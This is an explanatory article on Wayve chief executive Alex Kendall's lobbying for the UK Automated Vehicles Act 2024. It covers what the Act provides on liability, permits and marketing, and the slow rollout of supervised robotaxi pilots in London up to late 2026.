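# Alex Kendall on self-driving regulation and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

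## Who is Alex Kendall, and what does the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 do?

Alex Kendall is chief executive of Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for cars, which he co-founded in 2017. He has a doctorate from the University of Cambridge in computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images. Wayve supplies its software to carmakers and fleet operators for use in their own vehicles. On its website, Wayve (2026) offers carmakers an "AI Driver" for all levels of driving automation. In September 2026, it began supervised rides in London with the ride-hailing company Uber. How much such software can earn depends heavily on whether the law lets a car drive with nobody watching the road, so Wayve stands to gain directly from the legal changes Kendall has asked for.

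The most important of those changes is the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (the AV Act), which became law on 20 May 2024 and which Kendall welcomed. Most of it applies to England, Wales and Scotland. British traffic law was written for human drivers, who need a licence, have to obey road signs and may be taken to court after a bad crash. If software does the driving, it is unclear who has those duties. The AV Act divides most of them between companies and sets a test that a vehicle must pass before the people inside can stop watching the road.

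### Origins

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that review the law and recommend reforms, to look at automated driving. They published their joint final report in January 2022. The Commissions wanted a firm legal line between features that help a driver and features that drive the vehicle themselves. They argued that once a vehicle crosses that line, the person in the driving seat should no longer be responsible for how it drives. Parliament kept that idea, and much of the Commissions' vocabulary, in the 2024 Act.

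### The self-driving test

To meet the test in section 1 of the AV Act, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or the road so as to step in immediately. A car with a safety operator, a trained person behind the wheel who watches the system and can take over, is therefore not travelling autonomously in the legal sense, however little that person has to do. A vehicle travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence, or would bring a penalty charge, if a person had been driving.

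A vehicle can pass the test in one place and fail it in another because the assessment depends on where and in what conditions the vehicle is meant to drive. This suits Level 4 automation, in which a vehicle drives itself without human supervision within set conditions, such as one city.

The Act requires the Secretary of State to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles explaining how ministers will judge safety. Under section 2, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to reach a safety level "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with these vehicles on the roads than without them.

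The phrase resembles an existing test. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless and dangerous driving are already judged against the standard of a competent and careful driver. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. On that reading, a fleet that only matched the national crash rate could still fall short. But the AV Act sets no crash rate, mileage or test score for deciding whether a vehicle meets the standard. Ministers must apply the standard when they frame the principles, and then have "particular regard" to those principles when they assess a vehicle. Much therefore depends on the contents of the Statement.

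### Authorisation, and the company behind the vehicle

If a vehicle passes the test and meets any further requirements in regulations, the Secretary of State may authorise it, either individually or as a type. The authorisation must identify the self-driving feature, explain how to switch it on and off, and list the places and conditions in which it may be used.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, the company legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Its general duty is to ensure the vehicle keeps passing the test, which matters because the software changes with each update. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The AV Act doesn't reserve the role for carmakers, so in principle either Wayve or a manufacturer that installs Wayve's software could take it on.

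### User in charge, or no user in charge

Each authorised feature falls into one of two modes, and a person's legal position in the vehicle depends on which it is.

A user in charge is someone who sits where they could control the vehicle but is not controlling it because the self-driving feature is on. For example, a private car might drive itself on a motorway and hand back control at the exit. While the feature is engaged, the user in charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or drifting out of its lane. The protection can last a little beyond the handover if the car has left the person in a bad position and they then react as a careful and competent driver would.

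It does have limits. The user in charge loses the immunity if:

- the car has issued a "transition demand", a warning to take over, and the time for responding has run out (unless the car then fails to cope with the lack of response as its authorisation requires);
- the user leaves the car somewhere it should not be parked;
- the offence is an unpaid toll or road charge;
- the user has deliberately tampered with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, or knows that someone else has.

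The user in charge still counts as the driver for other purposes. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so it does not protect someone who is drunk or has no licence.

On a journey with no user in charge, nobody in the vehicle has any duty to drive. Instead, a licensed operator must oversee the trip by detecting and dealing with problems, which need not involve steering the car remotely. Nothing in the text stops one company from being both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity. Running a vehicle on the road without a driver would be a new offence unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

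### Permits for taxis and buses

Taxi, private hire and bus laws were also written for vehicles with drivers, so Part 5 of the AV Act provides for an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit. While the holder provides a service under the permit, the older licensing rules do not apply to the vehicle. The permit can cover vehicles on trial as well as finished ones.

The Secretary of State grants permits in England, and the Scottish and Welsh Ministers grant them in their own countries, except that the Secretary of State grants permits for bus-type vehicles in all three. For a service that resembles a taxi or minicab, every local licensing authority in the area must consent. For one that resembles a bus, the body that controls bus services under a franchising scheme must consent, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). An authority that doesn't reply within six weeks, or refuses without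 giving written reasons, counts as having consented.

So local authorities have a veto, but they have to use it promptly and explain it. Members of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, think this is too little. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the Assembly's Transport Committee argues that the power to license these services should pass to TfL itself.

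Before granting a permit, ministers must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that it is likely to affect. Permit holders must publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people.

### Who answers for a crash?

Suppose the whole AV Act is in force. A woman in Brixton books a driverless taxi. A software company is the authorised self-driving entity, and a ride-hailing firm holds both the operator licence and the APS permit. The car runs a red light at a junction and hits and seriously injures a cyclist.

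The passenger answers for nothing. She had no duty to drive or to watch the road.

The cyclist claims against the vehicle's insurer. This rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the AV Act amends to cover authorised vehicles. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was negligent. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which might well be the software company.

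If a self-driving car drives through a red light, that is a traffic infraction, and the software company must answer to the regulator for it. The law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes the self-driving entity as "primarily responsible for the offences", but under the Act the company is not prosecuted in the driver's place. The Secretary of State can order it to prevent a repeat, order it to put right or compensate for the harm, or fine it. Regulations set the maximum fine and may tie it to turnover. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, immediately if the danger is urgent, and the company can appeal to a tribunal.

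If the ride-hailing firm's breach of the operator rules was the sole cause of the infraction, the orders and fines go to that firm instead of the software company.

Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information that it has a duty to provide. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison, or 14 if honest information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the company's offence is also guilty. If Wayve became a self-driving entity, Kendall, as chief executive, would presumably count as a senior manager.

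If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills someone, but the company was honest and took proper care, the case could end in fines and a suspended authorisation without anyone being convicted under the AV Act. Some victims' families may find this gap hard to accept. More general criminal law, such as corporate manslaughter, would still apply.

A separate inspector may investigate why the crash happened. The inspector's job is to reduce future risk and specifically excludes deciding blame or liability, much as in air, rail and marine accident investigation. Inspectors can demand data and, normally with a warrant, search premises. Their reports cannot give an opinion on blame, but may contain findings from which a reader could infer it. The Secretary of State must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform generally and publish a report every year.

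The result would be different in the supervised cars that Wayve and Uber now run in London. Those cars operate under private hire licences, the ordinary licences for pre-booked cars, and the human in the driving seat remains legally responsible throughout (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

### Marketing

The AV Act also restricts what companies may call their products. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027 reserve eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", for vehicles officially recognised as able to drive themselves. A broader offence in section 79 covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself.

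The concern is that a driver who believes the advertisement will stop paying attention. Wayve itself used one of these words when it announced its London service, with a driver in every car, as the first "autonomous rides" in the UK. It is unclear whether the new rules would cover such a phrase, because they protect people who use a vehicle on the road and the definition does not specify whether that includes paying passengers.

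### What is in force?

According to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, only Part 7, which covers general matters such as definitions and the making of regulations, took effect at Royal Assent, so that step did not put driverless cars on the road. Ministers decide when the rest starts. Much of it would also do little without secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. For example, the operator licensing scheme does not exist yet, because the Act only gives ministers the power to create one. Ministers must consult before making almost any of these regulations, which takes time.

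The following position for December 2026 is based on the latest commencement notes to the AV Act, which run to 12 June 2026, and on the later marketing regulations.

| Provisions | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 7 | Definitions and general matters | In force since 20 May 2024 |
| Sections 55 and 56 | Tampering with vehicle software; fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
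| Part 5, except section 84 and small parts of section 89 | APS permits | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Section 93 | Power to make authorities supply data on traffic restrictions | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Section 78 | Protected marketing terms | Regulations made; they take effect on 7 January 2027 |
| Section 79 | Confusing marketing | Not in force |
| Part 1 | Self-driving test, authorisation, operator licensing, sanctions | Not in force |
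| Part 2, sections 46 to 54 | User-in-charge immunity and new driving offences | Not in force |
| Part 3 | Police powers and accident inspectors | Not in force |

Permits could come early because they are also open to vehicles on trial, which need no authorisation. But the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the Statement of Safety Principles. The government consulted on a draft from June to September 2026, and *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) still described it as a draft on 27 November. Under the official programme, which SHMA quotes, the aim is to implement the AV Act in 2027.

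## Why did Kendall press Parliament to legislate quickly?

In 2022 Wayve could test its cars on British roads as long as a safety operator sat behind the wheel, but it had no clear legal way to run a commercial service without one. Kendall wanted an Act of Parliament to provide that legal route. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) records his fullest explanation, which he gave on 26 October 2022 to MPs holding an inquiry into self-driving vehicles. He sat beside Paul Newman, founder of Oxbotica (now Oxa), an Oxford company that also makes self-driving software.

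The law Kendall wanted was in doubt when he appeared before the committee. The government had announced legislation in May 2022, in the Queen's Speech, which lists the bills planned for the coming session of Parliament. In August it promised to include self-driving in a wide-ranging Transport Bill and to have the first vehicles in use by 2025. Then on 19 October Anne-Marie Trevelyan, the Transport Secretary, told the same committee that the bill would no longer be introduced that session. According to Travel Weekly's *Transport secretary shelves plans for major bill promised in autumn*, she was still asking for a narrower bill on new transport technology. Mark Harper replaced her on 25 October, the day before Kendall's hearing.

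### His arguments

Kendall told the MPs that his most important point was the need for a bill in that session. He said that a delay to the bill might also delay the 2025 date. An Act would only be the first stage, with secondary legislation to follow. Jack Brereton, a Conservative MP, asked whether ministers were being too optimistic about the pace. Kendall thought that 2025 was "not wildly optimistic", but that any later date would put the benefits at risk.

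Kendall also said that Wayve had raised $260 million and was spending it on technology developed in the UK. If the law never came, he said, the company would be "in a really tough spot". He later added that a firm public commitment from the government would bring in more investment. Without a date for the law, Wayve's investors could not tell when driverless services would start to make money.

He also warned that other countries were legalising driverless vehicles or had already done so. Those countries, he said, would get the benefits first, and companies would develop the intellectual property there instead of in Britain. Newman agreed about the urgency, but his company, Oxbotica, was less exposed because it also sold software for mines, ports and airports, where road traffic law matters much less. Kendall interrupted to say that the real opportunity was on public roads, and that this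 was why the legislation was needed.

To show what was at stake, Kendall cited the government's estimate of a £40 billion opportunity by 2035. This is a forecast of market size, and Claims Journal reported in June 2023 that it accompanied a forecast that around 40% of new cars could have self-driving capabilities by then. It doesn't measure what Britain would lose by legislating a year later, which was the decision ministers faced.

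Kendall's last argument was about safety. He said that without regulation, nothing would define what was safe enough to deploy. He said Wayve would never deploy a vehicle less safe than a careful and competent human driver, but other companies might. This was hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if driverless services were illegal until Parliament acted, a reckless rival could not lawfully launch one either. He still had a point, because the old law was unclear in places. Ben Gardner, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the same inquiry that it had "gaps and grey areas", and a less careful company might have tried to use them.

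### What he conceded

Ruth Cadbury, a Labour MP, asked whether the technology could already do more than the law and the roads allowed. Kendall said it could not. It was still in development, and he called claims that it would arrive "next year" misleading. Huw Merriman, the committee's chair, said he was surprised because he had expected the innovators to be ahead of the regulators. Kendall said every Wayve car had a safety operator and would need one "for the next couple of years". When Merriman suggested that the cars could manage without one, Kendall replied, "Not in all scenarios."

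These answers make Kendall a more believable witness, because a company seeking investment has an incentive to say the opposite. He wanted Parliament to start early so that the rules and the technology would be ready together, not because the law was holding back a finished product. When Merriman suggested that both should arrive by 2025, Kendall agreed, but said the rollout would be gradual even then.

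His own estimate was too short, because four years later Wayve's cars in London still have safety operators. So for at least part of the time that Britain had no law, Wayve could not have run a driverless service anyway. The delay could still have hurt Wayve by discouraging investors and customers, but that harm is less direct and harder to measure.

Other witnesses doubted that an Act would achieve much by itself. *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), the House of Commons Transport Committee's inquiry report, records Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick saying that even with primary legislation "tomorrow", nobody could approve the technology because the detailed safety requirements did not exist. Jack Stilgoe of University College London thought much of the work would lie in redesigning institutions and regulators. The transport writer Christian Wolmar went further, arguing that the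 fundamental questions needed answers before any legislation.

### Bradshaw's challenge

Ben Bradshaw, a Labour MP, pointed out that the country was on its third Transport Secretary in two months and had lost the Transport Bill. He asked what gave the witnesses any confidence that the government would prioritise the law they wanted.

Kendall did not claim to have much evidence that the government would legislate. He said Wayve had taken a few ministers out in its cars and was keen to work with the government. But the industry had heard earlier in the year that the law would come in that session, and now it did not know whether it would. "We are nervous," he said, and he asked again for a public commitment. Bradshaw said this sounded more like a wish and a prayer than hard evidence. Newman, who called himself "pathologically positive", replied that he was counting on ministers' fear of missing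 out.

Bradshaw was not against the law. Six weeks later he was attacking the government for failing to produce it.

### From the dropped bill to Royal Assent

On 7 December 2022 Harper himself appeared before the MPs. Bradshaw asked him to commit to a law on self-driving vehicles before the next election, and Harper replied that he could not promise specific legislation (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022). Gareth Davies, one of the department's two most senior officials, said he had recently seen Wayve's chief executive and that the technology had advanced faster than many people expected. He said the department understood what the industry needed, but it needed legislation. Two weeks later Harper (2022) sent the committee a list of his department's legislative priorities for the session, which did not include self-driving.

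On 16 December 2022, Kendall and 16 others signed a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, reproduced in AXA UK's *Cross-industry letter calls for Government to keep its commitment to self-driving vehicle* (2022). They asked him to keep the promise to legislate by 2025 and warned that Britain's reputation with investors was at risk. Some of their evidence was weak. They wrote that automated vehicles could cut accidents by 93% by 2040, but they cited a paper about distracted driving at junctions without traffic signals.

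Wayve's staff used stronger language than Kendall. In late 2022 Sarah Gates, who ran the company's public policy, said in City AM's *‘Cutting through the noise’* that any short delay would turn into a much larger lag. In 2023 she told the newspaper, in *Experts fear UK will be left behind in lucrative race to develop*, that "flip-flopping" would put investors off and that Britain could become "completely uncompetitive" if it did not legislate in the next session. Kaity Fischer, a commercial vice-president, told Claims Journal that without a law Wayve "would be forced to move to other markets for deployment". Kendall had told MPs that the technology might be developed abroad, but he had not threatened to take Wayve's services there.

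The Transport Committee agreed with the industry on timing. In a September 2023 report, it called for a bill in the next session and warned of "significant and lasting damage" to the industry and to the country's reputation if none came. Kendall welcomed the report, saying in City AM's *UK risks losing ‘competitive advantage’ in race to develop self-driving cars* that it set out an urgent need for legislation if the UK was to remain a leader. His comment there did not mention the MPs' call for a cautious, gradual introduction or their complaint that the proposed safety standard was too weak.

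The bill finally appeared in the King's Speech on 7 November 2023. Kendall said the planned law "gives us the confidence to continue investing" in UK research and development and staff (Lancefield, 2023, *Bill to enable self-driving cars to be used on Britain’s roads*). The next day, Harper rode through Westminster in a Wayve car and said afterwards that the bill made Britain "the place where companies like Wayve want to invest" (The Independent, *Britain will lead the world in self-driving cars, says Harper*).

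When the AV Act became law in May 2024, Kendall called it "a critical milestone" and thanked the government. In the same statement, quoted in Trans.info's *AV Act paves way for self-driving vehicles to operate on UK roads*, he warned that there was "still some way to go with secondary legislation" before the country saw the full benefits, though he was confident that ministers would give it priority. By then the government had moved its date for self-driving vehicles from 2025 to "as soon as 2026".

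### How Wayve lobbied

Kendall's public appearances were part of a wider effort. In April 2023 MPs and peers launched an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for self-driving vehicles. Such groups have no official status and often depend on outside sponsors. Its sponsors were Wayve, the insurer AXA, the law firm Burges Salmon and the engineering consultancy WSP. The APPG grew out of an older group. AXA UK's *Industry calls on the Government to ensure Transport Bill delivers benefits of* describes that older group as having the support of AXA, Burges Salmon and WSP, with no mention of Wayve.

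The sponsors paid Hanbury Strategy, a consultancy, to act as the group's secretariat. Parallel Parliament's *Self-Driving Vehicles APPG* lists the combined value from all four companies as £27,001 for the year from April 2023 and £28,501 for the year after. These are small sums for a company with $260 million. The sponsors got regular access to politicians who were already interested. One of them, the Scottish National Party MP Gavin Newlands, had questioned Kendall in October 2022 and became an officer of the group in May 2023, while the Transport Committee's inquiry was still going on.

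Later in 2023 the APPG for Self-Driving Vehicles published a policy paper, *The economic, environmental, and safety benefits of self-driving vehicles*. Its first recommendation was a bill in that year's King's Speech, and its second was a scheme for driverless trials within months. The group openly thanked the sponsors by name in the foreword. But it wrote that it wanted to demonstrate an "independent" consensus for faster legislation, although Wayve was a sponsor and took part in one of the two workshops where the group gathered its evidence.

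Wayve also offered MPs rides in its cars. Nickie Aiken, an MP on the committee that examined the bill, took one before the committee began its work. Wayve kept offering rides after the Act had passed, and according to Westminster Brief, an MP said in a debate in October 2025 that a trip the day before had been "reassuring". A smooth ride shows that the system can cope with one set of streets on one occasion, but finding out how often it would make a serious mistake takes a very large number of miles.

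None of this is unusual for a company in a new industry. Wayve's interest in the outcome does not make Kendall's arguments wrong, but it does affect how much weight they deserve. His concessions deserve the most, since they brought him no commercial benefit. Warnings that investment would go elsewhere deserve less because they are easy for a company to make and hard for an outsider to check. The number of voices calling for a law is also a poor guide to the strength of the case. Wayve gave evidence to the Transport Committee, helped to fund the APPG, and signed the letter to Sunak alongside its investor Microsoft and its trial partners Asda and Ocado. All of them drew on much the same government forecast of about £42 billion.

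### Did investors need the law?

Kendall was right about the timetable. The bill missed the session, and the 2025 date was missed too. In June 2025, Wayve and Uber were still preparing their London pilot, according to Cambridge's Department of Engineering. But an earlier bill might not have been enough to meet the 2025 date. More than two and a half years after Royal Assent, the main parts of the AV Act are still not in force. If Parliament had passed the same Act in the summer of 2023 and ministers had worked at the same speed, the system would still have been unfinished at the end of 2025.

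His argument about investment is harder to judge. In May 2024 Wayve announced that it had raised $1.05 billion, about four times what it had raised before. The Japanese group SoftBank led the round, the chipmaker Nvidia joined as a new investor, and Microsoft, an existing investor, put in more money. These investors evidently did not need driverless services to be legal by 2025.

Kendall could fairly reply that investors had the certainty he had really been asking for. The bill reached its third reading, the last main stage in the Commons, on 1 May 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] Debate* (2024), so anyone investing that month could see that it was about to become law. Claims Journal put Wayve's total funding at around $260 million in June 2023, the same amount Kendall had mentioned eight months before. On these figures, Wayve raised little or nothing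 while the law was in doubt and a great deal once it was nearly certain.

The same dates would also fit if the investors cared mainly about the technology. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI companies in 2023 and 2024, regardless of British traffic law. When Kendall discussed the round in Trinity College Cambridge's *Alumnus Dr Alex Kendall accelerates the development of self driving cars*, he pointed to Wayve's long-held belief in "end-to-end AI", which means training one neural network to turn sensor data into driving instead of hand-writing separate modules. Wayve also had staff in Silicon Valley and Vancouver, and it could sell its software to carmakers anywhere. It had raised its first $260 million before there was a bill.

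It is also possible that the law affected where Wayve spent its money more than how much it could raise. Kendall's statement on the King's Speech was about research and jobs in the UK, and Fischer's warning was about where Wayve would run its services. Testing this would require knowing how Wayve divided the $1.05 billion between countries and how it would have divided it without the Act, and we can't infer either from the size of the round. Gates and Fischer had both said what would happen if Parliament failed to legislate in the session that began in November 2023, but Parliament did legislate, so nobody found out whether they meant it.

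## What did Kendall say about the earlier pilots, and what happened?

On 10 June 2025, about a year after the AV Act became law, Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander announced that companies could pilot small driverless passenger services from spring 2026. They would not have to wait for the full Act, which the government still planned to bring into force in the second half of 2027. The announcement gave Kendall the firm public commitment he had asked ministers for in 2022.

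According to the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*, the previous government had expected fully autonomous cars on the roads by 2026, and its successor had delayed that to the second half of 2027. The June announcement restored the 2026 date, but only for pilots, so the acceleration was smaller than it sounded. Uber told the BBC it was "ready to go" straight away.

The pilots covered services resembling taxis and buses, which the public might book through an app. The Department for Transport's *Driving Innovation* (2025) excluded private cars, so nobody will be able to buy a self-driving car before the full AV Act takes effect. This limits what the pilots can do for Wayve, because much of its business is selling software to carmakers.

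In the same announcement, Kendall said the earlier date made the UK "a leading destination" for Level 4 vehicles and would help build public trust. He said Wayve could now "prioritise the UK for early deployment". Two years earlier, his colleague Kaity Fischer had warned that without a law, Wayve would have to deploy elsewhere.

Wayve and Uber announced that day that they planned to run public road trials of fully autonomous vehicles in London, after working with the government and TfL on the approvals. Kendall called it "a defining moment for UK autonomy" in a statement reproduced in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve*. He said the companies were preparing to put Wayve's software "into real service on the streets of London", but he gave no launch date.

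### The permit route

Companies have been able to apply for an APS permit since 15 May 2026. One company can apply alone, or several can share the roles. A driverless taxi service needs three approvals: an exemption from some vehicle rules, an official listing of the car as self-driving, and the permit itself. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the process runs roughly as follows:

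1. The applicant discusses its plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicles, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which handles the permits, and the government's unit for automated vehicles.
2. Officials make a preliminary assessment, and may ask to see the car drive. They decide whether there is enough evidence to go on to a full review.
3. The VCA examines the safety evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended.
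4. The Secretary of State lists the car under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as able to drive itself safely.
5. The DVSA assesses the passenger service. It reads the company's plans for safety, safeguarding and accessibility, visits its operations and inspects the cars. This can happen at the same time as the VCA's work.
6. The DVSA consults the police, other emergency services and affected traffic authorities, and asks the local licensing authority for consent. In London that is TfL.
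7. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

Most of the safety evidence goes into a safety case, a structured, documented argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The applicant must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Assessors audit how the company develops and tests its software, check the safety case, and then run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Like the AV Act, the guidance sets no mileage or crash rate, so much depends on the assessors' judgement. Staff in a remote control centre may advise the car but not drive it. Once the service is running, the company must send a first report of certain incidents within 24 hours of learning about them.

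TfL must answer yes or no within six weeks. According to the official guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), any bargaining over the number of cars or the area they cover must happen before the formal request. TfL doesn't have to judge whether the car drives safely, which is the job of the VCA and the DVSA. If TfL refuses, the application ends, and the legislation gives the company no specific right of appeal.

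### The private hire route

The other, much older route lets companies test automated cars on British roads without any special permit if a competent, licensed person is ready to take control. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the Department for Transport to the London Assembly, Connick (2026) explains that a trial carrying passengers must also meet the normal rules for passenger services, which require private hire licences for pre-booked cars.

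Because the licensed driver remains legally responsible, nobody has to certify that the car can drive itself.

The AV Act also allows APS permits for trials with a safety operator. But DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the page where applications start, is only for services without a safety operator. A company that wanted to keep a person at the wheel therefore had good reason to use private hire licensing, as Wayve and Uber did.

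### The London service

TfL had licensed the cars by early August 2026, Ingham (2026) reported in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly.

Paid rides began on 3 September. Passengers who request an ordinary Uber may be matched with an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E running Wayve's software, at no extra cost, and can switch to another car before it arrives. Wayve said that at launch the cars could go anywhere in London except the airports. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, reported that there were 12 of these cars on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

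The June 2025 acceleration did not make this service possible, because private hire licensing existed long before and the new permits were for removing the driver. On 4 September, Popa reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Kendall's prediction that Wayve would give the UK priority has therefore come only partly true, since London has a Wayve service but not the Level 4 deployment he was talking about.

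### Why is there still a driver?

Popa argues that the reason is legal rather than technical, which is correct with regard to the licence. But Wayve and Uber launched under that licence more than three months after the permit route opened, and the law does not explain why they did not use a permit.

Wayve's software may not have been ready, but that can't be the whole explanation for the lack of permit applications. Kendall told MPs in 2022 that Wayve's cars could not manage without a safety operator in all scenarios, and Wayve would have to prove that this had changed to get a permit. But on 15 October Wright (2026) reported in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three prospective London operators had formally applied. The other two were Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, which already runs driverless taxis in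 American cities, and a partnership between Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, and the Chinese company Baidu.

Anonymous sources blamed TfL, telling the Financial Times that it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed before they could launch. Kersley, who interviewed current and former TfL insiders, thought the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a political struggle at City Hall. TfL was still drafting its guidance in mid-October. Since an application ends if it is refused, it makes sense for a company to wait until it knows what TfL wants.

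Keir Starmer's government had promised the pilots, but by summer 2026 Andy Burnham was taking over. In July The London Economic, citing the Financial Times, reported that Burnham's team wanted to slow the arrival of driverless taxis in London. One member of the team had asked "what's the point and who's it for". A drivers' union called for a pause, telling TaxiPoint this would put public safety ahead of "corporate lobbying".

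### The partnership of May 2026

On 12 May 2026, the Department for Business and Trade and Wayve signed a memorandum of understanding to work together on safety assurance, large-scale simulation and fitting self-driving technology into production cars. Three days later, another department opened the permit scheme to applications.

Kendall said he was "delighted to deepen our collaboration" with the department. His comments in *Government and Wayve sign partnership to accelerate Britain’s self driving future* were mostly about manufacturing in the UK and thousands of skilled jobs in the supply chain. He also mentioned "transformative benefits to road safety" from self-driving vehicles at scale, which he assumed would come.

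Under the agreement, Wayve will share what it learns from trials with the government and regulators, partly to inform future regulations and standards. This is awkward because the government is promoting Wayve as a British success, its agencies will decide whether Wayve's cars are safe enough to run without drivers, and Wayve will help supply the evidence for the rules. The business department does not grant the permits, which gives some separation, but ministers who have praised a company and counted on its jobs may find it harder to turn it down.

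Regulators need this information, and only companies running trials have it. However, Wayve could choose what to share, or the rules could suit its technology better than a competitor's. Publishing the trial data would let outsiders check, but the announcement mentions no plan to do so.

In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) makes a broader complaint about a "love affair" between politicians and technology entrepreneurs, and says the national government has held no informed discussion of what driverless cars would mean.

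### Objections from the London Assembly

The Assembly's Transport Committee did hold such a discussion, and in October 2026 it concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome these services. Its report covers driverless services in general, not only Wayve's.

The London Assembly Transport Committee noted that operators' safety claims come from studies in American cities, and doubted that the results would apply to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the claims even for the US. Witnesses also described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. Supporters reply that software does not get tired, drunk or distracted, and the Department for Transport says human error contributes to 88% of collisions. That figure doesn't measure how many crashes self-driving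 cars would prevent, since they can make errors too. The committee's doubt is reasonable, but a lack of evidence from London does not show that the cars would be more dangerous there.

Congestion also worried the committee. The mayor's transport strategy aims to cut traffic by up to 15% and to have 80% of trips made by public transport, walking or cycling. Thomas Ableman, a former TfL director, gave evidence that driverless taxis could add to delays, according to CILT(UK), the professional body for logistics and transport. Cars driving empty between bookings would add traffic. Cars that hesitate could also block narrow streets. Wolmar overtook a test vehicle that had stopped in a one-way road, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. In response to fears that it would flood the streets, Waymo said it had operated 1,000 vehicles in total in San Francisco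 since starting full service there in 2024, Fortune (2026) reported.

Driverless services could make travel easier or harder for disabled passengers. The cars on trial can't take wheelchairs, and without a driver nobody would be there to help an older or disabled person get in. But a blind person who can use an ordinary car might gain some independence. The government expects driverless services to help people who cannot drive, and Waymo lists accessibility among its benefits. The committee was unconvinced by the plans for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency.

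Private hire drivers told the committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The committee called for a fair transition, including retraining. Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher had responded to the same fear by saying, "We're not here to replace anyone," and describing its cars as one more option for passengers. But if those passengers would otherwise have paid a driver, some drivers will lose work even if Waymo doesn't intend it. The government forecast 38,000 new jobs by 2035, but its announcement did not subtract any driving jobs lost.

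In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, 42% opposed driverless passenger services and 29% supported them (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). The survey came before Wayve's paid rides, so it can't show whether pilots would build trust, as Kendall claimed.

The committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleet sizes once the full AV Act applies. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL currently has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Connick defended the current division of powers, arguing that national permits keep safety standards consistent, and said there were no plans to change it. Mayor Sadiq Khan was nevertheless lobbying for more powers by 1 November, and had raised the possibility of capping numbers.

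### Promised dates and what happened

| Promise or forecast | Who and when | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless passenger pilots from spring 2026 | Government, June 2025 | Applications opened on 15 May; none from the three London operators by 15 October |
| Fully autonomous trials in London, with no date | Wayve and Uber, June 2025 | Paid rides since 3 September, with a driver in every car |
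| A London passenger service by the third quarter of 2026 | Waymo, January 2026 | No formal application by 15 October |
| Self-driving passenger services in London in 2026, if TfL approved | The trade body techUK (2026), July 2026 | Only supervised rides by 1 November |
| Public rides in London in 2027, possibly supervised | Freenow and Baidu, 2026 | Tests with safety operators in Brent since 28 July |
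| Full AV Act in the second half of 2027 | Government, June 2025 | Still the plan |

The government met its spring deadline, on 15 May, for the part of its promise that it controlled. But it had also said that people might be able to book a driverless car from spring, and in London they could not. By mid-October no one had formally applied, and a safety review, site visits and TfL's decision were still to come, so a driverless service before the end of 2026 was very unlikely.

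## What kind of rules does Kendall want, and how does he see those of the US and the EU?

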